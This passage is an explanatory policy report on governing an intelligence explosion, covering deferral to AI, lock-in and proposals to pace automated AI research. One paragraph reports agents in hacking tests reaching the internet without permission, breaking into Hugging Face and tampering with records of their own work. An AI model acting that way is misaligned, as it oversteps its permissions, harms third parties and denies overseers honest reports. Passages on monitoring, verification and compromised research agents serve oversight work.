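| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | Chances to set good rules could disappear |
| Competitive pressure | Reckless countries or companies outgrow careful ones | Chances to prevent it could disappear |

They add two more. One is making sure people get the benefits, since a richer world could still leave most people with little. The other is whatever nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to plan for except by getting better at making decisions in general.

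The list is so broad that it could justify almost any project. It is more useful as a set of things to test than as a list of priorities.

### Problems that arrive before the help

Preventing people from using AI to seize power is the clearest example of a task that can't wait for smarter systems. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country. A superintelligence built afterwards wouldn't help undo this, because it would belong to the people who had taken control. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to seize power with the help of people who already had some.

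AI may also get good at misleading the public before anyone has AI that can reliably protect public debate. Similarly, in safety research, AI is already good at reducing measurable failures but poor at judging which research is sound. Officials who wait for "aligned AI" could therefore get a system that is excellent at some parts of their problem but untrustworthy on the most important part.

Even good AI help is useless if the people in charge can't or won't use it. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Politicians also tend to choose advisers for loyalty, and might choose AI advisers the same way. Work on secure systems, procurement rules and standards against flattery would let governments use later AI sooner and benefit more from it. That is a reason to act early even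 on problems that people plan to leave to AI.

### Chances that disappear

Some opportunities close because early rules tend to stick. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Others close because the work takes years. Countries need time to negotiate a treaty, and people need time to learn a subject well enough to judge advice about it. Political terms also last for years, and whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives will probably decide how people first use it.

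Bargaining power can also disappear. Today's AI researchers could refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines, and a company can't easily replace all of them. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, so researchers may be losing it now.

One exception is an agreement that is possible only while nobody knows who will win, a condition philosophers call a "veil of ignorance". MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them.

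A simple model shows why. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that a share x of the total resources is worth √x, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The race is then worth 0.5 to each country on average, while an even split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Both should therefore agree to share before the race is decided. A country that has already won would refuse, because it would be swapping 1 for 0.71.

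In the model, the opportunity also shrinks gradually. A country with a probability p of winning will accept any share worth at least p to it, which means a share of at least p².

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Most the other country could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| 80 percent | 64 percent | 36 percent |
| 98 percent | 96 percent | 4 percent |

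When one country is far ahead, the two can still make a deal, but the weaker one would hardly welcome it. Waiting for AI to design the perfect agreement could leave that country far worse off than a clumsy agreement would.

However, the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help with this too. The model also leaves out leaders who care more about defeating a rival than about their own share, and leaders who wrongly believe they are certain to win. The argument shows that both sides could gain from an early agreement, but not that they would reach or keep one.

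### Two questions about space

Taken together, the exceptions suggest four things to ask about any decision that people are tempted to put off:

- Will the decision still be open when AI can help with it?
- Will the people who make it have good reason to trust that help, and be willing to use it?
- Will anyone lose much in the meantime?
- Will any agreement it requires still be possible?

Engineers may someday want to know how to build a probe that can reach another star, but they lose almost nothing by waiting for smarter systems. Nobody needs the answer yet, a later system could work it out much faster, and people could test the design before relying on it.

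Who may launch such probes, and who owns what they reach, is a different matter. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that claimed much of the solar system could outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone. Other stars might go to whoever reached them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easy to defend, though they know of no standard study of the question.

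Today's governments can leave the division of the galaxy for later, since they would probably do it badly now and better advice may come. Early on, they would need only a rule that nobody launches for other stars until there is wide agreement. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that any new space law make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international consent. A rule on resources within the solar system could be written to take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

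Such a clause would meet little opposition now because hardly anyone has a stake in the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new international agreements on space by about 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior civil servants. But lack of interest also makes the clause hard to get, because the officials involved don't expect rapid expansion into space for decades, if ever.

Many other decisions also divide into a large question that can wait and a small rule that keeps it open. Drug discovery doesn't, and the case for deferring it is less clear. If researchers could find a treatment by 2032 and AI would find it in 2033, their work gives everyone with the disease an extra year of treatment. If AI would find it in 2030, their work gains patients no time. The decision depends on forecasts of AI progress, which are poor. Collecting good medical data is a safer investment because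 it helps whether people or AI do the search.

### How AI could make things last

People need to keep decisions open only if some outcomes would be very hard to undo. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how that could happen in *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if people were notably unsure of its long-run outcome beforehand and a much smaller range of outcomes is likely afterwards. There is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary lasting influence.

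Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AI system that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that system the means to enforce it, such as control over police and military robots.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check that the working systems still have the same goal after years of learning.

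MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. That step would also stop small errors from building up over generations, because every check would go back to the same original.

However, Step 1 assumes that somebody has solved alignment, and Step 4 requires the original to judge systems that have learned a great deal since. People face the same problem in judging a successor smarter than themselves. The government could avoid this second problem by never improving its AI, but then it would have to be sure that no rival could overtake it. Permanent rule is therefore most plausible for a government without rivals, or for several that can each defend themselves indefinitely.

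AI-driven science could remove other causes of change, such as dictators dying and children growing up to disagree with their parents. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. In a milder case, with no dictator, people could make the prevailing morality of their time permanent by choosing the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children. Moral progress could then stop, if it happens partly because new generations start afresh.

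Almost nothing in history has lasted, which seems to count against all this. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that societies have stable states to settle into.

A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.01 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. A regime could therefore be likely to last that long without being indestructible, but AI would have to reduce the risk from the usual causes of collapse a hundredfold and keep it that low, which would be very difficult.

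Nobody has shown that lock-in could happen. *Weak point in "most important century"* describes the main discussion of lock-in in its author's own essay series, which relied on the idea, as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that any of the proposed mechanisms will operate. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that no data can yet confirm. But even a modest probability of lock-in justifies some care over decisions that might cause it.

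### The long reflection and viatopia

The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is the "long reflection", which Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then take its time to work out what is worth doing before committing to any grand project. Ord suggests that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes an account from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which humanity considers whether to try to spread to the stars and people can improve their own thinking along the way.

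MacAskill has since proposed a looser aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, people who disagree about the ideal society might agree that they want scientific knowledge, material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, and ways to settle disputes without war. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

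MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but earlier generations' utopias mostly look horrible now. Piecemeal reformers fix the most urgent problem and then the next. He thinks this isn't enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to choose between, say, curing diseases sooner and going more slowly to stay safe. Viatopia doesn't settle that choice either. Its list includes both abundance and low risk, and MacAskill leaves how to trade one against the other for later work.

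Smaller measures might serve the same purpose. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

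If technology moved ten times as fast during an intelligence explosion, a law with a 20-year term would stay in force through 200 years' worth of change. MacAskill therefore suggests that a term could end after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of years. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes another idea, a global constitutional convention that the participants keep extending as they discover more to consider.

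### What delay costs, and who would enforce it

About 60 million people die each year, and AI-driven medicine might save many of them. Supporters of the long reflection can answer that ten thousand years is a trivial share of a future that might last billions, but this doesn't help the people who would die during the wait.

A better reply is that only the irreversible decisions have to wait. People could cure diseases and get richer while they argued about what to do with the stars. This reply works well for space, since hardly anyone alive would be worse off if nobody left the solar system this century. It works much less well for AI, because the systems that could cure diseases soonest may be the ones that create the danger. Delaying those systems would also delay the cures, and people have to weigh that harm against the risk.

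Enforcing a long reflection is a harder problem. The economist Robin Hanson opposes the idea in a blog post titled *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021). A single group that left early could claim the resources everyone else was still discussing, so somebody would need the power to stop every such group, everywhere, for centuries. An authority that strong might itself be what the reflection was supposed to prevent.

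*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a related objection to the plan, which assumes that people can remove nearly all risk of extinction before they make any other fateful choice. If they remove that risk through worldwide surveillance or one country's dominance, they will already have made the most important choice.

MacAskill acknowledges the danger of relying on one powerful body and prefers to spread power among several companies, several democracies or the whole world, under arrangements that expire. Sharing power among several enforcers makes abuse less likely but raises the chance that one of them defects. An enforcer that no longer wants to step down can also ignore an expiry date unless someone else is strong enough to enforce it. Viatopia is meant to preserve many possible futures, yet also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These aims are in tension because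 a structure that nobody can overturn is itself a kind of lock-in.

These objections are close to decisive against a reflection lasting thousands of years, at least until someone describes an enforcer people could trust for that long. They are much weaker against a ten-year delay on one kind of launch, because rockets are hard to hide, few countries can build them, and a bad rule would soon expire.

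### Whether anyone can tell what will help

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that people today know which actions will improve the future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves analysed this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Many unknown effects aren't troubling. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. But we have no more reason to expect harm from this than benefit, so the possibilities cancel out.

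Greaves is more worried about cases with real arguments on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. Donating to a charity that hands out mosquito nets saves lives, but it also affects the size of the population. That could have good or bad effects later, and these could outweigh the lives saved. If people can't say whether the later effects are more likely to be good or bad, they can't say whether the donation does good overall.

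Many plans for superintelligence could either help or do harm. A campaign for fair rules in space could prevent a scramble for resources, or it could start one by showing governments how much they could gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest slowing the intelligence explosion to give people time, but also that starting it earlier might help, because software would then have less room for sudden improvement later. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support opposite actions. MacAskill expects many of the ideas in his Forethought essay on improving the future to prove misguided, and says some could do more harm than good.

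His main reply to sceptics is that lock-in can stop effects from fading with time. This addresses the view that nothing done now will matter in a thousand years, but not Greaves's objection, because an effect can last forever even if nobody could have predicted that it would be good. If anything, lock-in makes the problem worse by making mistakes permanent.

MacAskill argues more successfully that cluelessness would affect nearly everyone's priorities. Many people treat preventing extinction as the one clear way to help the distant future. In his essay on lock-in for Forethought, he guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those guesses, the region would stay empty only about a quarter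 of the time. Someone who wants to save humanity for the sake of the distant future must therefore also believe that humanity's replacements wouldn't be much better. Sceptics can't easily make an exception for extinction, but this argument gives them no reason to stop being sceptical.

Experience provides weak evidence that early work can matter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalls attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, before it came out. He thought the work was too speculative to have much impact, but it became enormously influential. However, this is one success chosen in hindsight, and influential work isn't necessarily beneficial. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues more modestly that many of the proposed actions may achieve nothing, but that they should help on average if lock-in is likely this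 century. Greaves's argument challenges the claim that they help on average, because that claim requires people to weigh the good and bad effects.

Doing nothing also has lasting effects, so being unable to predict the distant future is a reason to prefer reversible actions whose main benefits come soon, not a reason to defer. A rule that military AI must refuse to take part in a coup would be useful within a few years, and legislators could amend it if it caused trouble. People can see its value without predicting the next thousand years. Deciding today how to divide the galaxies would require such long-range predictions, and that decision can wait, provided that nobody launches spacecraft to claim them first.

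## Proposals for setting the pace

Leaving decisions to smarter AI works only if people have time to make that AI trustworthy. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, asked the US government to help them get more time. They called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, but didn't specify the tools. In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that "pace" could cover many different policies.

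| Measure | What triggers it | Who acts | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside audit | Nothing, because it runs all the time | AI companies | Auditors see company records |
| Speed limit | A new model, or a fixed period | Companies, perhaps under a regulator | Capability tests, or records of computing power |
| Pause at a threshold | A test result or an expert finding | Companies or governments | Outside evaluators |
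| Emergency convention | The start of an intelligence explosion | Governments | Inspectors confirm that each country has paused |
| International agreement | Whatever the parties agree on | Governments | Inspectors monitor chips and energy use |
| Deterrence | A rival's attempt to pull far ahead | Rival governments | Intelligence agencies watch |

### Reporting and outside audit

Governments can't decide whether to slow AI research without knowing how fast it is going. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that rapid automated development could leave them unaware of new threats, such as better cyberattacks, until it was too late to prepare. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the public currently depends almost entirely on patchy information that AI companies release voluntarily.

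Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would show how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Companies would also report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their algorithms are improving, to help officials notice an explosion early.

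Fist and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily publish similar figures, including how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They would require disclosure only for risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They think the commercial risks of publishing are manageable, since rivals probably know most of the technical facts already. Anthropic evidently disagrees, because it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Confidential reports to a government would avoid much of this problem, so Chan and colleagues' version seems more likely to produce the important figures.

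One of the year's most serious incidents shows how little current law requires. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. California and New York both require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but according to Fist and colleagues, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

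Auditors could check what the companies report. Chan and colleagues suggest placing them inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan for "embedded evaluators", described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would have the access of an employee and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Examining training also matters for security. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that AI research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems, and tests of the finished model might not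 reveal it.

Roughly a dozen people could measure the pace of research at five companies every quarter by repeating METR's study of Anthropic. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities is a much bigger job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a compulsory test before release will be only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs it. In the US, that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year.

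Reports also go out of date. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a quarterly report would cover as much change as two and a half years bring at today's pace. An audit system designed for today's pace would have to report more often as research sped up.

### Speed limits

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders suggested that the world might agree to limit growth in frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. They didn't say what the rate should be or how to measure it.

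The main difficulty is measuring the pace. After a year of test scores, METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic's speed-up still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a law had set the limit at twice the old pace, a regulator couldn't have told from those scores whether Anthropic had broken it. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look worse on the tests used to enforce the limit.

Computing power is easier to measure, so a regulator could limit that instead. But algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, so a fixed limit on training runs would still let capability grow. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall by about two-thirds each year. Limiting the computing power for experiments would slow research if useful experiments have to be large. If small ones are enough, the limit would have little effect, and an intelligence explosion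 is also most likely in that case.

Amodei's latest proposal would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

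A waiting period sets a minimum generation time by law. In Ord's analysis, a minimum of this kind stops growth from accelerating indefinitely. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if all work on its successor stopped during the wait.

| Time to build each generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8 percent longer | 50 percent longer |
| 30 days | 47 percent longer | 4 times as long |
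| 7 days | 3 times as long | 14 times as long |

So a wait between generations has little effect at today's speed but a large one in the fast explosion that people fear most. The length of the wait also matters a great deal. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI software, the gain in a year would be 16-fold with the 90-day wait and about 67 million-fold with the 14-day wait.

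Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes superintelligence might be six generations away once the loop takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six 90-day waits to about a year and a half.

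He is right that 14 days gives safety researchers almost nothing. The actual delay would be shorter than the table implies, because Anthropic's staff and its older models can keep working on the successor during the wait. A rule that applies to each new model also encourages companies to save up improvements and release them in bigger jumps, which are harder to check. The experiment is still useful because it tests whether a company can keep a powerful model away from its own researchers, and whether outsiders can confirm that it did.

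### Pauses at a threshold

Fist and colleagues prefer a conditional rule, under which the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and computers from that research to making AI safer, protecting society from AI's effects or putting existing models to wider use.

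A conditional rule can appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible gives up nothing by agreeing to a pause that only an explosion would trigger. The rule also partly answers the objection that slowing AI delays its benefits, because researchers could still use existing models to look for new drugs during a pause. Fist and colleagues add that AI could improve much faster than it does today without triggering the pause.

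This reply is less convincing for a long pause, since some cures might need more capable models than exist now. The need to defend against other AI systems is another argument against pausing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls it the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Such models could find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before attackers used them. But this argument assumes that the attackers' AI will keep improving, so it would be much weaker if rivals slowed down too.

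Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed a threshold, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about Anthropic's own. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who judges disputes.

Under another proposal, the US would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts found that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The panel would use technical benchmarks, investment and economic data as guides. During the pause, an international convention would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

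The convention would meet when the danger was easier to see and AI could give better advice than it can now. A fixed starting point might also make it easier for politicians to act, because gradual change rarely forces a decision. But the US would need a lead of well over a month, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models were only four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The plan would fail if the explosion took days and be unnecessary if it took decades. Even if the explosion's length fell between those extremes, a month is far too short to negotiate several treaties from scratch, so diplomats would have to write most of the text beforehand.

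### Agreements that rivals can check

The most serious objection to slowing down is that a pause by one country or company might hand the lead to a less careful one. Amodei shares it. He says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that chips and electricity have many other uses, and that whoever cheated might gain the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the methods and trust took decades to develop.

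Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what they are being used for. Electricity use can help locate them, since large data centres need a lot of it. To check how the chips are used, a company could be required to record all its computing work, and inspectors could re-run a random sample on machines they trust. If 1 percent of the recorded work breaks the rules, 300 samples have about a 95 percent chance of including some of it. If only 0.01 percent does, the chance is about 3 percent.

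Inspectors couldn't sample work on chips they don't know about. If a leading company could run 20 million AI researchers, a secret project with 1 percent as many chips could run 200,000. But the project would have little computing power left for experiments, and nobody knows how much that would slow its research.

OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. Their argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years, while only a few companies have enough computers to build it. But better algorithms would make a delay harder to enforce over time. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. A long delay would therefore require limiting algorithm research as well as chips.

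Fist and colleagues want the US to start developing the technology now. They propose a consortium of government and industry, prizes for new methods, and one data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. They also want the US and China to prepare verification measures together through their existing talks on AI. The two countries would need this groundwork to agree safely to slow down, though it wouldn't commit either of them to doing so.

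### Deterrence

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would fear that the rival might dominate it or lose control of the system. The state would therefore have good reason to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on data centres. If every state expected this response, none would gain much by racing ahead.

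Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring states to trust each other. But they have to recognise the event that triggers it, and an intelligence explosion driven by software might happen without any change visible from outside the data centres. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival attempts one in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would detect 80 percent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. An alarm would then be right only about 30 percent of the time. Governments that attacked in response would usually be attacking a country that had made no attempt, and that country might have nuclear weapons.

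Chan and colleagues recommend that states share incident reports, run war games, and make clear whether and how they would respond to a rival's scale-up. Clear warnings would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding. Fear of sabotage may also make an agreement with inspections more attractive. That is probably the best use of deterrence, which is too dangerous to be the main plan.

### Three fuller plans

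Chan and colleagues combine several of these measures. They want governments to see what is happening inside companies, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one. Those preparations include emergency plans for a loss of control or a sudden fall in employment, and rules to keep governments' own AI systems within the law. They stress that governments must prepare in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began. The list is long and mostly contains things that policymakers "should consider", perhaps because 22 authors had to agree on it. They include Pachocki and one of Anthropic's founders as well as prominent academics.

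In the RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues find that no publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and that it is unclear how much automation speeds up research. Given this uncertainty, they look for policies that perform well however AI develops, as a planner trying to minimise regret would.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. They spend the decade working on alignment, spreading power widely and keeping their choices reversible. Life still changes very quickly, and by the mid-2030s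 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

The plans differ mainly in how much governments would have to do before the evidence is clear. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, better reporting will help only if governments use it to slow development. But a decade of restrictions would be a serious mistake if progress is going to stall anyway. Governments could begin with the measures that Chan and colleagues and RAND favour, which would also provide much of the information and technology that a deal like the one in *AI 2040* requires.

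### What developers have said about slowing down

The companies building these systems have become much more willing to talk about slowing down. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect and restrict the largest AI projects. They still planned to build superintelligence, because they expected enormous benefits and thought that stopping its development would be risky and difficult.

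Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. In June it argued that a pause by one company would be easy to arrange but would mostly change which company led. It said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause together. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted compulsory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research.

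Pachocki went further in September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

Six days later Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and that Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Later that month all three and the heads of Google, Meta and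 Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as safety audits.

Critics see a contradiction between Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's conduct. Singh reports that two researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay. Coxon warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Benton said that they were investing too little in safety. Häggström points out that Anthropic is in the race that Amodei wants to slow.

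The contradiction doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. A company might want everyone to slow down and still believe that stopping alone would achieve little. But every company can say this indefinitely, and then nobody slows down. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. The six-week training delay is only weak evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent after Amodei announced it, so investors don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much.

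Amodei still opposes stopping AI development entirely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a company's choices affect how dangerous AI will be, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to build it. Common Dreams quotes his view that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### Proposals before Congress

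As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on AI-run research |
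|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | The regulator could limit growth in capability and require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

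The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that addresses the self-improvement loop directly. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits would begin in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers.

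That power worries people who distrust governments as much as AI companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The risk is greatest where one official can stop a project by judging it dangerous. Congress could reduce this risk by publishing the criteria, applying them to every company above the same threshold, letting companies appeal to a court and making the power expire unless Congress renews it. Independent testers would also make it harder for an official to invent a danger. But these safeguards take time, so preventing abuse conflicts with acting quickly.

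Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, favours a narrower rule that would bar only AI-run development that people can't practically control. It would leave most AI-assisted research alone and so delay few of its benefits. But people usually lose control gradually. In August, Claude was already doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, and it isn't obvious at what percentage practical control would end. Lawmakers could require a named person to understand and approve each major training run, though people may approve things they barely understand. Ball's rule also wouldn't help if research stayed under human control but moved too fast for the rest of society.

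Others want to ban superintelligent AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw it permanently. If the ban worked, it would remove the danger by keeping superintelligence from being built. But an American ban wouldn't bind other countries, and a regulator would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone built it.

Any bill will be hard to enact. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. *Priorities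 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

States may act sooner. The FRONTIER Act originally barred them from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reports, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a revision in November would let more protective state laws stand. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

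### Measures worth having either way

Fist and colleagues propose five tests for a policy that governments could adopt now. It should target serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also not disadvantage careful companies and countries, and be hard to misuse.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection pass all of these tests easily, because AI agents have already caused harm without an intelligence explosion. A well-staffed testing agency also passes easily, because the government needs one to judge today's cyber and biological risks. Better security would make AI models harder to steal whether progress was fast or slow.

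Defences against engineered diseases are worth starting especially early. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Research into verification also takes years. Even if nobody needs verification to check a slowdown, it could still help officials trace restricted chips.

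Speed limits and compulsory pauses are harder to justify, since they would impose real costs if no intelligence explosion came. Congress could still write the rules now and have them take effect only if a set threshold is reached. Fist and colleagues worry that without prepared options, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. Voters have already passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them.

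## Whether human institutions could govern systems smarter than people

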